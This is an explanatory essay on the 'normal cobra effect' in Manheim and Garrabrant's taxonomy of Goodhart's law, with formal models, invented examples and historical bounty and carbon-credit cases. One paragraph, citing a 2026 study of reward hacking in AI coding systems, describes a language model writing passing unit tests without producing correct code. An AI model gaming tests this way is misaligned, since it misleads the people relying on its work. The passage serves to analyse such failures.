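# The normal cobra effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's account of Goodhart's law

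## What Manheim and Garrabrant mean by a normal cobra effect

In a normal cobra effect, someone who judges by a number rewards others for raising it, and they raise it through a cause that person had not considered, so the number stops reflecting what the person wanted. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant named the effect in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), which classifies the ways measures go wrong when people optimize for them. The word "normal" distinguishes it from a non-causal counterpart, in which people make the number unreliable merely by choosing among existing cases.

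The name comes from a story about India under British rule. The government, fearing venomous snakes, offered a bounty for every dead cobra. People began breeding cobras to kill them and collect the money. When officials found out, they ended the bounty, and the breeders released their now worthless cobras, leaving more at large than before. The story works as an illustration whether or not it is true. Manheim and Garrabrant, who cite the German economist Horst Siebert's 2001 book *Der Kobra-Effekt*, call the incident "supposed". The Friends of Snakes Society concluded in *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* that it almost certainly never happened.

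### Goals, metrics and the four Goodhart effects

Manheim and Garrabrant call whoever sets a metric and acts on it the regulator, which may be a government, a firm or the developer of an AI system. The goal, written G, is what the regulator wants, and the metric, M, is the measurable stand-in that guides its decisions or payments. The agent is a separate actor whose behaviour responds to the metric. In the cobra story, the government is the regulator and the people who bring in snakes are the agents. G is a smaller population of wild cobras, and M is the number of dead ones handed in. The government counts carcasses because nobody can count the living cobras in a city, and the count is a fair guide to progress as long as every carcass comes from the wild.

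A Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control.

Optimization can mean selection or intervention. Selection is choosing among existing cases by their score on the metric, as when a basketball coach picks the tallest applicants. Intervention is acting on the world to change the causes of the metric's value. A coach who puts the team in thick-soled shoes intervenes to raise the players' measured height, but doesn't make them better players.

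The classification of Goodhart effects began as a forum post, Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), which he published on December 30 of that year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the safety of advanced AI, announced the fuller version the following March in MIRI's *New paper*, where Garrabrant credits Manheim with helping to write it up. He distinguishes four mechanisms and illustrates them with height and basketball:

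- Regressional: the metric equals the goal plus some noise, so whoever selects for a high metric also selects for noise. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably play worse than the best player, whom Garrabrant puts at 6 feet 3 inches.
- Extremal: the relationship holds over the ordinary range and fails at extreme values. Robert Wadlow, at 8 feet 11 inches the tallest person on record, needed leg braces to walk.
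- Causal: metric and goal go together, but the metric does not cause the goal, so intervening on the metric can leave the goal where it was. Garrabrant's example is a person who wants to be taller, notices that tall people play basketball well, and starts practising basketball.
- Adversarial: an agent with different goals from the regulator's brings the effect about. Aspiring professionals who know that teams want height might simply lie about theirs.

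Garrabrant also gives a test for the causal kind, which goes away if the regulator only selects cases where the metric is already high and does nothing to raise it. For example, choosing an algorithm by its score on a set of test inputs does not change how any of the algorithms performs.

Regressional, extremal and causal Goodhart effects are facts about how variables relate to one another, whereas an adversarial effect is one that a certain sort of actor produces. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a 2019 forum post, raised this difference as a problem and called the adversarial category too broad to be very useful. Manheim replied in the comments that the paper had itself described adversarial Goodhart as less clear than the other kinds and in need of further work. He added that failures involving several agents are all underlying single-agent failures that misaligned goals or poor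 coordination bring about. If he is right, every adversarial effect is also an effect of another kind, and the label "adversarial" identifies who caused it. The normal cobra effect fits this reading, since it is a causal Goodhart effect that a paid agent produces.

### Agents with their own designs and agents on a bounty

Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial Goodhart by how the regulator affects the agent's goal. In adversarial misalignment, the regulator leaves that goal unchanged. The agent has its own aims, knows that the regulator will choose based on the metric, and acts so that the choice serves those aims. Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gives the example of electricity markets that set production and prices by a known optimization rule. An owner of power plants or lines can schedule maintenance to push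 prices in its own favour, as Enron legally did. Enron could predict how the rule would respond and planned around it, though nobody had offered it a reward for improving some measure of the grid.

In a cobra effect, the regulator modifies the agent's goal, usually through an incentive, to correlate it with the regulator's metric (Manheim, 2018, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*). For example, a farmer with no particular interest in dead cobras becomes interested in them when the government starts to pay for them. The cobra effect is non-causal if the agent then spoils the metric by selection alone, and normal if the agent changes the causes behind the metric.

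This boundary is somewhat blurred, because a regulator who merely selects by a metric, and lets people know it, already gives them a reason to raise it. Garrabrant wrote that optimizing for a proxy gives adversaries an incentive. The player who lies about his height gets no bonus per inch, but his contract may still depend on his height. The most natural way to draw the line is to ask whether the regulator intended to change the agent's goal. A regulator who offers a bounty plainly does. A published admissions criterion is harder to place, and readers could reasonably classify it either way.

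### The definition and its model

In Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, a normal cobra effect occurs when a regulator modifies the agent's goal to correlate it with the regulator's metric, and the agent, whose goals still align only incompletely with the regulator's, then changes the causal structure in a way that creates a Goodhart effect. The model starts from one equation:

G_AR = G_A0 + M_R

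Here G_A0 is the agent's original goal, M_R is the regulator's metric, and G_AR is the agent's goal once the incentive is in place. G_AR does not include the regulator's own goal, G_R. A government can pay for cobra carcasses because it can count them, but it cannot pay directly for the absence of cobras. So it adds the metric to the agent's goal and hopes that this will also advance G_R. An agent who maximizes the sum serves G_R only to the extent that the most convenient way of raising M_R also does.

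The old goal stays in the sum and affects the outcome. If a cobra hunter cared only about the number of dead cobras, he would hunt and breed as much as he could. But he still values his safety and time, so he chooses whichever activity produces dead cobras more safely and quickly. If that is breeding, he breeds cobras instead of hunting them, and the incentive reduces the hunting it was supposed to encourage.

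Next the agent finds and changes a cause of the metric, called Y, that was unobserved or constant when the regulator chose the metric. For the bounty, Y is the number of captive-bred cobras handed in. If W is the number of wild ones, the count is M = W + Y. As long as nobody breeds cobras, Y is zero and the count equals W. An official who checked the metric against past records would find a perfect fit, and no number of such records would reveal Y, because it had always been zero. Y rises once the bounty makes breeding cobras profitable. The failure is hard to catch in advance by statistical means because the data supporting the metric come from before anyone had a reason to exploit it.

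It is unclear what "changing the causal structure" means here, since bred cobras could always have added to the count and the breeders altered how many there were. Mateusz, writing up ideas from the research group Convergence Analysis in *goodhart typology via structure function and randomness*, addresses this with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Strictly speaking, acting on a variable cannot change a causal diagram. But if somebody's diagram leaves out a variable on which the other relationships depend, a change in that variable will look like a change in the structure. The official's mental diagram had an arrow from wild kills to the count but none from breeding. Mateusz files adversarial Goodhart under cases where the environment at the time of acting differs from the environment at the time of learning. This describes the bounty correctly but omits the interesting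 fact that the regulator's own payment made the environment different.

Manheim and Garrabrant classify the model as causal Goodhart through metric manipulation. The agent intervenes on Y, which feeds into the metric M but has no causal path to the goal G, so M rises while G stays the same. They also allow two other causal routes. The agent may act on a shared cause of the metric and the goal so that they no longer move together, or it may act on an intermediary on the path between them.

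The bounty can illustrate both if we invent some details. Suppose the official's real aim is fewer snakebites. Hunting around houses yields carcasses and also prevents bites, so it is a shared cause of the metric and the goal. Hunters who move to empty scrub with many snakes keep up the count without protecting anyone. Now suppose the clerk counts tails instead of whole snakes. The tail is then an intermediary between the kill and the official count, and a hunter who cuts one tail in two doubles his bounty without reducing the cobra population any further.

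Real cases can involve more than one route. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which sorts the failures of AI coding systems by Garrabrant's categories, describes the causal kind as one in which proxy and objective share a common cause and optimizing the proxy fails to move that cause. Careful development tends to produce both unit tests and correct code, so tests are normally a good sign. But a language model told to add tests can write passing ones without that care. Although tests and correct code normally share a cause, the model's action looks more like metric manipulation, since it raises the metric without changing that cause.

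### A bounty in invented numbers

This example uses invented figures and ignores natural births and deaths in the wild. A district starts with 1,000 wild cobras. In year one, hunters kill 300 of them for the bounty. By year two, some hunters have turned to breeding, and people hand in 100 wild cobras and 400 bred ones. The government then ends the bounty, and the breeders release their remaining 600 snakes.

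| Stage | Dead cobras handed in (M) | Wild ones among them | Wild cobras at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bounty | – | – | 1,000 |
| Year one | 300 | 300 | 700 |
| Year two | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| After the release | – | – | 1,200 |

Year two was better by the metric, since the count rose from 300 to 500, but wild kills fell from 300 to 100. At one rupee a snake, the government spent one rupee per wild cobra killed in year one and five in year two.

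The normal cobra effect is already complete at the end of year two, when the district has 600 wild cobras, 400 fewer than it started with. The population has fallen in both years, and it passes its starting level only when the breeders release their remaining stock. If they had killed that stock instead, or had held fewer than 400 cobras, the district would have ended with fewer cobras than it began with, but the count would have been just as useless as a guide to wild kills.

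The model also explains the release, though the metric plays no part in the explanation. When the bounty ends, M_R drops out of the agent's goal and G_A0 remains. An agent with that goal sees a caged cobra as a dangerous animal that costs money to feed. The owner kills it or releases it, whichever is less trouble, and nothing the government measured or paid for affects that choice.

### A broken metric and a worse problem

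The definition therefore requires the metric to diverge from the goal, but the original harm need not increase. That increase comes from the cobra story and from how most people use the phrase. Word Spy, an online dictionary of new words, defines *cobra effect* as an intended solution that makes the original problem worse. The earliest use it records is from a 2002 book about churches, which warns that groups that skip prototyping may grow quickly and suffer for it in the long run. That passage involves no payment for raising a number. Popular usage is broader than Manheim and Garrabrant's because it doesn't require an incentive, but narrower because it requires a worse outcome.

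Manheim keeps to the technical sense in the later *Multiparty Dynamics*, which attributes cobra effects to someone who creates an incentive without anticipating either how others can hit the target or how the incentive will change the system. Breeding cobras is an unforeseen way to hit the target, and the stock of caged snakes that breeders keep while the bounty lasts is a change in the system. Either could do harm, but Manheim's description does not require it.

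*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) gives two classroom examples with different outcomes. A school that rewards attendance may get more students into the room, but if the additional ones sleep through the lesson, learning stays roughly the same and attendance is no longer a reliable sign of it. A teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more might award marks for the number of questions. Students will then ask more questions, including ones that get in the way of learning, and so learn less. Both examples fit the definition of a normal cobra effect, because the students respond to a reward by producing the measured behaviour without the interest or effort that used to lead to it. By the dictionary's definition, only the marks for questions would count as a cobra effect.

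A regulator who relies on the dictionary definition will look for a worsening cobra problem and miss what is going wrong in year two of the hypothetical bounty. Wild cobras are still declining then, but four fifths of the money already goes to breeders.

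## The non-causal cobra effect and the line between the two

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* defines the non-causal cobra effect as a two-step process. The regulator first modifies the agent's goal to align with the metric, as in the normal cobra effect. The agent then selects among existing cases, which either worsens regressional Goodhart effects or produces extremal ones. Selection worsens regressional effects rather than producing them because any inexact metric already has some.

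Manheim and Garrabrant give the same equation for both cobra effects, G_AR = G_A0 + M_R. The incentive has the same form in each, so the effects differ in how the agent responds. A cobra breeder changes a cause of the metric, while the agent in a non-causal effect just searches. Only the definition of the normal effect mentions incompletely aligned goals. That seems right, because a searcher can do damage without having other goals. Someone who wanted only high scores would search wherever they were most common, including places where they mean little.

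The paper gives no concrete example of the non-causal kind. In February 2019, a LessWrong reader who had trouble visualizing it asked for one, but no answer appears in the thread. The paper was last revised three days before that request. The two examples below are invented.

### Illustration (a): searching where luck is larger

An investor wants skilled fund managers and pays a scout for each one he finds with a high return last year. Let G be a manager's skill, X the manager's luck and M = G + X the return, all in percentage points above or below the average. Suppose G and X are independent and normally distributed around zero, and G has a variance of 1. The expected skill of a manager with return m is then

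E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X))

If luck also has a variance of 1, expected skill is half the return, so a manager who beat the average by 4 points has an expected skill of 2 points. The investor works this out from the records of ordinary funds and sets the scout's fee accordingly.

The scout then searches among funds that hold volatile shares, where luck has a variance of 3. Expected skill in these funds is only a quarter of the return, so a return of 4 points indicates 1 point of skill instead of 2. But about 23 in 1,000 managers of volatile funds beat the average by 4 points or more, against about 2 in 1,000 managers of ordinary funds, so searching there earns him roughly ten times as many fees for the same amount of work. He hasn't coached anyone, altered a record or changed how any fund invests.

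In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant advises people who face only regressional effects to keep choosing the highest score, even though it overestimates the goal. This advice fails once the scout's list mixes managers of ordinary and volatile funds. An ordinary-fund manager with a return of 3 points has an expected skill of 1.5, while a volatile-fund manager with a return of 4 has an expected skill of only 1. Garrabrant also suggests estimating the true value with a second proxy whose error is independent of the first. The investor could use next year's returns for this. If luck doesn't carry over, the scout's 4-point managers from volatile funds will beat the average by about 1 point, and the investor will notice that they have half the skill he paid for.

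### Illustration (b): hunting in empty scrub

In the earlier example, the government wants fewer snakebites, but the hunters leave the houses for empty scrub, where cobras bite nobody. The official's records come from hunting near the houses. If a hunter catches one snake a day near the houses and three in the scrub, moving triples his income, but he no longer protects anyone.

This is an extremal effect of the type Manheim and Garrabrant call a change in regime. The regulator has the relationship right within the observed range, but a different relationship holds beyond it. One of their examples is an instrument that reads wind speeds too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can tolerate. They also describe model insufficiency, in which one relationship holds throughout but the regulator oversimplifies it, as when someone fits a straight line to a slight curve.

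The same hunters appeared earlier as an example of a causal effect. Both descriptions are accurate, because the line between the two cobra effects depends partly on what one counts as a case. If each cobra is a case, the hunters select, since the scrub cobras already existed and the hunters take the ones that are easiest to catch. They intervene if the case is the district's whole year, because they change where hunting happens. Captive-bred cobras are easier to classify as causal, because nobody can select a snake that would not exist without the bounty.

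### Garrabrant's sampling test

Garrabrant's test for causal Goodhart is whether the failure disappears when the regulator only selects. To apply it to the normal cobra effect, imagine an official who looks through records from before the bounty and picks the districts where people killed the most cobras. Nobody was breeding snakes then, so these districts had many wild kills. The failure disappears, so it is causal. The records must predate the bounty, because an official who picks the people with the most carcasses after it starts will pick the breeders.

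The scout only sampled, so there is no intervention to remove. If the investor had personally picked the 4-point managers from the volatile funds, their expected skill would still be 1 point, so the effect is not causal. The scrub hunters are harder to classify. If earlier records include hunting in the scrub, an official who picks the highest counts will pick scrub hunting, and the failure remains. If nobody hunted there before the bounty, the official cannot pick it from the records, so the failure disappears and the same behaviour counts as causal.

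Mateusz draws the line differently, by asking which part of a causal diagram somebody got wrong, whether it was the structure, the functions that relate the variables, or the distribution of the random components. An official who overlooks breeding has the structure wrong. One who expects a scrub cobra to matter as much as a house cobra has the function wrong, and Mateusz classifies extremal Goodhart as this kind of error. The investor has the right variables and the right formula but is mistaken about how widely luck varies. Mateusz warns that a plan designed for chance noise will probably fail if an adversary has selected the noise. The scout isn't trying to hurt the investor, but his fee has much the same effect as an adversary's selection.

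How much this distinction matters is debatable. In a footnote about agents who exploit a regulator's metric without any incentive payment, Manheim and Garrabrant say that such agents could alter the causal structure instead of selecting, and that it seems unclear whether the difference is critical. The difference does affect how a regulator could detect the problem. An inspector can find a breeder's cages, but checking the scout's list turns up only real managers with real returns. Since no single entry is wrong, the investor has to ask where the names came from or measure the managers again.

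### When selection stops helping and when it harms

In illustration (a), a higher return still indicates more skill within either group. Whether further selection keeps helping depends largely on how often extreme values occur (the tails of the distributions). *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where pushing the metric further is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it does harm. It mostly assumes that the metric's error is independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption and defines four outcomes for a regulator who keeps only the cases above a rising threshold.

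| Outcome | What happens as the threshold rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Metric and goal stay correlated among the selected cases, and the expected goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but the expected goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The expected goal falls to its minimum |

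Normal distributions give the benign outcome. If the goal has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, the expected goal among cases above a high threshold m is approximately m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). With c = 0, the multiplier on m is a/(a + b), which gives the half and the quarter in illustration (a). Majka and El-Mhamdi state the result for goals that vary more than the error. That condition guarantees a positive multiplier, but it isn't needed when the covariance is zero. So an investor who demands a higher return gets better managers even from the volatile funds, though average skill rises by less than the average return. Among managers who all exceed a very high threshold, however, the exact return is almost no guide to who is more skilled.

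El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a simple case of the weak law, in which the goal is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution. An exponential tail has the same shape beyond every point, so past a certain threshold a higher score gives no further information about the goal. A scout who raised his standards beyond that threshold would search longer without finding better managers.

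For the strong outcome, Majka and El-Mhamdi use an exponentially distributed goal and a heavy-tailed error, linked so that large errors tend to accompany small values of the goal. In the investor's case, the least skilled managers would make the wildest bets. Nearly all extreme returns then come from wild bets, and the expected goal above a threshold m shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where b is now the shape parameter of the error and a larger b means a thinner tail. With b = 3, doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter, and with b = 4 to an eighth. Surprisingly, the expected goal falls faster when the tail is thinner, because a large error of a given size then tends to come with an even smaller goal.

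*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes results of this kind. It treats the relative thickness of the two tails as the main factor, but notes that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions. Majka and El-Mhamdi's example suggests that the link between goal and error deserves equal attention.

A high correlation in past data offers little protection if the error has a thick tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with such errors and a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% of cases can be counterproductive, and that safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. By their rough rule for normal errors, a correlation of 0.99 would allow selecting as few as about one case in 50 billion.

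Neither model contains a paid agent, and Majka and El-Mhamdi leave adversarial settings to later work. But a regulator who pays someone else to search no longer controls how hard or where that person searches, and both affect the outcome. The scout gains by raising the threshold and by choosing the group with the most variable luck. Hard selection can have a similar effect even if no one intends it. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, the tail of the error is thickest when the goal is very low, so extreme scores come mostly from very bad cases. The expected goal then falls without limit, even though the error averages zero at every value of the goal.

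### Objections to the adversarial category

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* later softens both its complaints about the adversarial category, which concern its breadth and its definition by agents. The paper still objects to the mixed definitions because they make it hard to show that the categories cover everything without overlapping, but it concedes that it may be impossible to do better. In its revised view, the adversarial category is worth having but needs subdividing.

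The critic's tentative subdivisions concern how somebody misspecified the incentive, whereas the two cobra effects differ in how the agent responds. In one subdivision, the reward is highest in the wrong place. In another, the highest point is right but the slope is wrong somewhere along the way, as when a tax rate jumps from 10% to 15% at a certain income and gives people just below it a reason not to earn more. The critic also suggests a group for corrupted information, and quotes the case of Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, whose bonuses for higher reported earnings encouraged executives to inflate the accounts. This is metric manipulation, so it belongs with the normal cobra effect.

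The critic also objects that regressional Goodhart isn't Goodhart at all, which bears directly on the non-causal effect. If height is an imperfect guide to basketball ability, and equally imperfect among very tall people, then choosing players by height gives imperfect results, but height has not become a worse measure. This is a fair point about ordinary noise, but it does not apply to the worsened noise in illustration (a), where a return of 4 points now indicates half as much skill as before because somebody started paying for high returns.

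Manheim replied that multi-agent failures are single-agent failures underneath. He also pointed out in the comments that only some of them arise between a person who delegates and a person who acts. Others come from several parties overusing a shared resource, or from one agent directly corrupting another. He had already criticized his own paper on similar grounds in the forum post *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, where he wrote that its account of the adversarial case "focuses far too much on the Agent-Regulator framing".

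### Manheim's five multi-agent failures

That post contained the first version of a list that Manheim developed in *Multiparty Dynamics*, which a journal published in 2019. It has five ways for agents to cause one another's failures:

- Accidental steering: agents change a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate. Fishing fleets in several regions can each judge their local catch correctly and still push the whole stock past the point of collapse.
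- Coordination failure: agents clash although their goals are compatible. Scientists may spend so much effort competing for grants that less research gets done.
- Adversarial optimization: an opponent exploits gaps in the victim's model, as when a chess engine picks the openings its rival plays worst.
- Input spoofing and filtering: an opponent feeds the victim false evidence or hides true evidence. Fake reviews do this to a rating system.
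- Goal co-option: an opponent controls the computer or data on which the victim relies, and changes its objective or its output.

Manheim discusses the cobra effect after his list of five failure modes, not as one of them, and he doesn't separate the normal kind from the non-causal kind there. He writes that incentive payments are not fundamentally different from the other failure modes but can create or amplify any of them, and that cobra effects can also lead to the simpler single-agent failures. For example, the breeders and the scout both responded to a payment, but the breeders produced a causal failure and the scout a regressional one.

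## What the records of real reward schemes show

Horst Siebert's 2001 book gave the cobra effect its name, and people usually set the story in Delhi. But the newspapers and government files that the Friends of Snakes Society collected mostly concern Madras, Bombay and Bengal. The journalist Ayesha Le Breton also found little evidence for the Delhi version (*The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze*, 2024).

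### The Indian snake bounties

In 1872 the government of Madras began paying two annas, or threepence, for each venomous snake killed. People claimed rewards for 74 snakes in March 1872 and 425,057 in March 1873. The bill for the year was £15,728, or about 1.26 million snakes at threepence each. On 28 May 1873 the government halved the reward and restricted it to cobras. That September the *Morning Advertiser*, a British newspaper, repeated a medical journal's remark that some people "alleged" that snakes were being bred for the reward. The writer doubted this because the uncultivated scrub seemed to hold an unlimited supply of wild snakes.

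The totals cannot show whether people were breeding cobras, because more hunting and more breeding would both raise the count. The order is better evidence, since officials who believed that people were breeding cobras would hardly have kept the reward for cobras and dropped it for every other snake. The Society thinks the officials wanted to save money, which seems right, because the newspaper estimated that the count would have tripled if every district had been equally keen.

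In 1877 the Bombay government reviewed its records, which included 140,828 snakes killed in the district of Ratnagiri in one year. Officials decided against higher rewards because they thought these would "put a premium on breeding them", but they mentioned no one who was actually breeding snakes. Ten years later the same government asked the Bombay Natural History Society whether people were breeding snakes for the money. The Society's secretary, H. M. Phipson, replied that this was "highly improbable", and that as far as he knew cobras had never bred in confinement. He suspected that the rumour arose because people who found snake eggs kept them until they hatched, then claimed the reward if the young were venomous.

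Phipson wanted the government to encourage this, and it did remove snakes from the wild. But it also made the count a worse measure of progress, because many hatchlings would have died young anyway and each one counted as much as a full-grown snake.

Joseph Fayrer, the senior medical adviser at the India Office in London, rejected the breeding theory in 1891, arguing that venomous snakes grow too slowly to be profitable. He favoured bounties, so he had a motive to dismiss an objection to them. That seems to make him a weaker witness, though the Society considers him a good one because he found breeding implausible despite his support for bounties. His argument also would not apply if officials paid for hatchlings, since nobody would have had to wait for them to grow. A breeder would still have needed adult cobras that mated in captivity, so Phipson's evidence counts for more than Fayrer's.

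A trial in Bengal in 1874 largely failed, partly because the two-anna reward was only about a day's ordinary pay for dangerous work. In 1876 an English local paper printed the boldest version of the rumour, hinting that people had reared nine tenths of the cobras killed in the province. The total for 1875 was 82,391, so this would mean about 74,000 home-reared cobras.

The Society rescues snakes and wants people to stop using the term "cobra effect", so it has a stake in the answer. It found no contemporary record of a breeding operation and no prosecution, but this is too weak to support its conclusion that the story almost certainly never happened. A few villagers who raised snakes for small change might have left no trace, though a large trade, a government decision to end the bounty because of it, and a mass release of cobras would probably have left some. In Madras, the 1873 order reduced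 the reward but did not end it. The full story therefore looks unlikely, though small-scale breeding remains possible.

A further search could start in the North-West Provinces, where breeding would have paid best. Fayrer's 1878 list of rewards ranges from half an anna, the lowest rate in Bombay, to two rupees (32 annas) in the North-West Provinces. The rumours the Society found come from provinces that paid four annas or less.

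The Society did find documented cheating of another kind, in which officials in some earlier wildlife schemes falsified records or paid inflated claims. It blames poor colonial supervision for this, but a false entry raises the count even though no animal was killed, so it is metric manipulation whoever makes it.

### Hanoi's rat tails

Better evidence of people farming pests for a bounty comes from Hanoi, then under French rule. In 1902 the authorities feared an outbreak of plague, which fleas carry from rats to people, and the city's new sewers were full of rats. The French hired Vietnamese exterminators to hunt them there, the historian Michael Vann told the American radio programme Freakonomics. Vann found about a hundred forms in the French colonial archives that list the rats killed in two districts from April to July. The forms record 7,442 kills on 19 May and 20,114 on 12 June.

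These figures may not be results of the bounty. In Vann's account on the programme, the bounty came later, when the exterminators were making no visible difference. Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, which draws on a talk by Vann, gives the same order. The chronology is less clear in Vann's interview with Franceschini, in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, where the bounty seems to begin in April. The forms may include some bounty claims if the two schemes overlapped, but otherwise they are not evidence of how the bounty performed.

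*Cobra skin and rat tails* (Debroy, 2019) reports that the exterminators also earned one cent per dead rat. The public got the same price but had to bring in only the tail, because civil servants did not want to handle thousands of carcasses. The goal was fewer rats and less plague, and the metric was the number of tails.

The authorities overlooked cause Y, the supply of tails that did not come from dead city rats. Some people cut off rats' tails and let the animals go, and tailless rats appeared around the city. A health official discovered others farming rats in a village just outside the city limits. Vann also told Franceschini about a network that smuggled rats into Hanoi from all over Tonkin, the surrounding region.

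Releasing the rats made financial sense. Catchers earned two cents for a pair's tails whether they killed the rats or released them, but releasing them gave the catchers a chance of catching some of their young. Saigoneer puts the offspring of one pair at 35 to 70 a year. As in the invented case of the halved cobra tails, the catchers exploited the tail's role as an intermediary between the kill and the count.

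The farm, the smuggling and the tailless rats make Hanoi a well-supported case of the normal cobra effect. It is less certain that the bounty made the infestation worse. Debroy writes that Hanoi ended up with more rats than it started with, and Saigoneer quotes Vann saying something similar, but neither gives a count of living rats. The scale of the farming is also unknown, and most of the surviving accounts are French.

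### Waste gas made for credits

There are better figures for chemical plants than for rat catchers. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a project could earn one tradable credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, that it kept out of the atmosphere. HFC-23 is a waste gas from the manufacture of HCFC-22, a refrigerant. It is cheap to destroy and, according to *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015), about 12,000 times as potent as carbon dioxide. The goal was to reduce emissions below what they would otherwise have been, and the metric was the amount of waste gas destroyed. Y was the gas that plants generated only because they could profit from destroying it.

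The amount of HFC-23 equals the output of refrigerant multiplied by the waste rate, which is typically between 1.5% and 4%. Suppose a plant makes 1,000 tonnes of refrigerant at a waste rate of 2%. It can destroy 20 tonnes of HFC-23 and claim about 240,000 credits. If the operator lets the rate rise to 4%, the plant earns another 240,000 credits without making any more refrigerant. At €10 each, the extra credits are worth €2.4 million.

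The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), the Kyoto crediting scheme for developing countries, therefore capped both factors. The campaign group CDM Watch (2010) explained that a plant could claim credits only for output up to its highest level in three historical years, and only for waste up to a cut-off rate. With a cut-off of 2%, the extra 20 tonnes in the example would earn no credits.

The caps limit Y, but the incentive remains below the limit, so a plant that could run at a 1.5% waste rate still gains by running at 2%. CDM Watch found plants whose waste rates were below the cut-off when they could not claim credits and above it when they could. According to CDM Watch (2011), the scheme's board suspended the crediting method in 2010 after a United Nations panel confirmed major loopholes. A proposed revision based the output cap on average historical production instead of the maximum. CDM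 Watch (2011) called this an improvement but also wanted a stricter limit on the waste rate.

In Russia, projects dropped the caps partway through. Russia took part in Joint Implementation, a parallel scheme for industrialized countries that mostly left oversight to the host government. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) describes an analysis in which Schneider and Kollmuss compared project documents with monitoring data from four plants at two Russian sites. The plants made HCFC-22 or sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), which is used in electrical equipment and also escapes as waste. Two projects applied the CDM's safeguards in 2008 and 2009. In June 2011 they dropped these safeguards, retroactive to January 2010.

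Waste generation at these plants jumped to unprecedented levels in the second quarter of 2011 and stayed high. Most of the increase came from more waste per unit of output, not from higher output, so greater demand for the products cannot explain it. Schneider and Kollmuss estimate that the four plants received 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66% to 79% of all the credits they earned without safeguards. The timing is the best evidence of motive, since the jump coincided with the chance to profit from it.

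Some of the extra gas may have existed only on paper. Reports from two projects show more HFC-23 burned than generated in some periods, or negative leakage, which is impossible, and the auditor did not object. An SF6 plant in Perm produced waste at 16.9% of its useful output between 2008 and 2010, up from 2% before, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. Yet Kollmuss and colleagues say the project was developed and approved in 2011 and 2012, with credits claimed back to 2008. Either the operator anticipated the credits or somebody worked out the figures later. Inflating the reports would also be metric manipulation, and cheaper than producing the extra gas.

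The additional gas did little direct harm if the plants destroyed it. As Yeo explains, the harm came when other countries bought the credits and used them instead of cutting their own emissions. Normally the host country would have to make up the difference, because it gives up one emission allowance for every credit it issues. But Russia's target was so loose that the country had allowances to spare.

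In the CDM, the excess credits may have done little overall harm. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* reports that Resources for the Future, an American research institute, analysed 12 projects in China and Mexico between 2006 and 2013. The institute concluded that reductions that earned no credits nearly cancelled out the excess credits, so the projects had little net effect on emissions. These plants operated under the CDM's cautious rules, whereas the Russian estimate covers periods without safeguards. The two findings are therefore compatible, and they suggest that caps are worth having even when plants try to game them.

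### The Fort Benning pig bounty

In June 2007 Fort Benning, an army base in Georgia, began paying hunters $25 per wild pig tail, and raised this to $40 the following January. The goal was to eliminate the base's wild pigs, and the metric was the number of tails. Wildlife scientists already had cameras in two parts of the base, so they could estimate the number of living pigs without relying on the tail count. *Effectiveness of a Bounty Program for Reducing Wild Pig Densities* (Ditchkoff, Holtfreter and Williams, 2017) reports that hunters claimed 1,138 pigs during the study at a total cost of $57,296, while the herd appeared to grow.

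| | South area | North area |
|---|---|---|
| Bait, traps and night hunting | Allowed | Banned |
| Pigs per km², first survey (95% interval) | 1.52 (1.19–1.93) | 1.58 (1.15–2.18) |
| Pigs per km², last survey (95% interval) | 3.52 (3.01–4.12) | 1.95 (1.49–2.54) |
| Young per adult female, first and last survey | 1.06 and 3.38 | 1.00 and 2.91 |
| Pigs killed | 78 | 12 |

Bought tails would be a plain case of the normal cobra effect, with Y as the number of tails from pigs that had never lived wild on the base. The evidence for bought tails comes from Freakonomics, not from the wildlife study. A meat processor near the base said a few callers had asked for tails, and a taxidermist said people had tried to buy them from a friend's pig farm. A piglet cost $5 or $10, so the profit was obvious. Robert Holtfreter, one of the scientists, also found hunters' forms he could not believe, such as 30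 pigs from a sandy hill where tanks trained. But a staff biologist at the base had no record of bought tails, and few of the people interviewed thought cheating was widespread.

Cheating is not needed to explain why the bounty achieved so little. Before it began, hunters were already killing an average of 939 pigs a year, and the herd had remained stable. The base was largely paying for kills it used to get for free.

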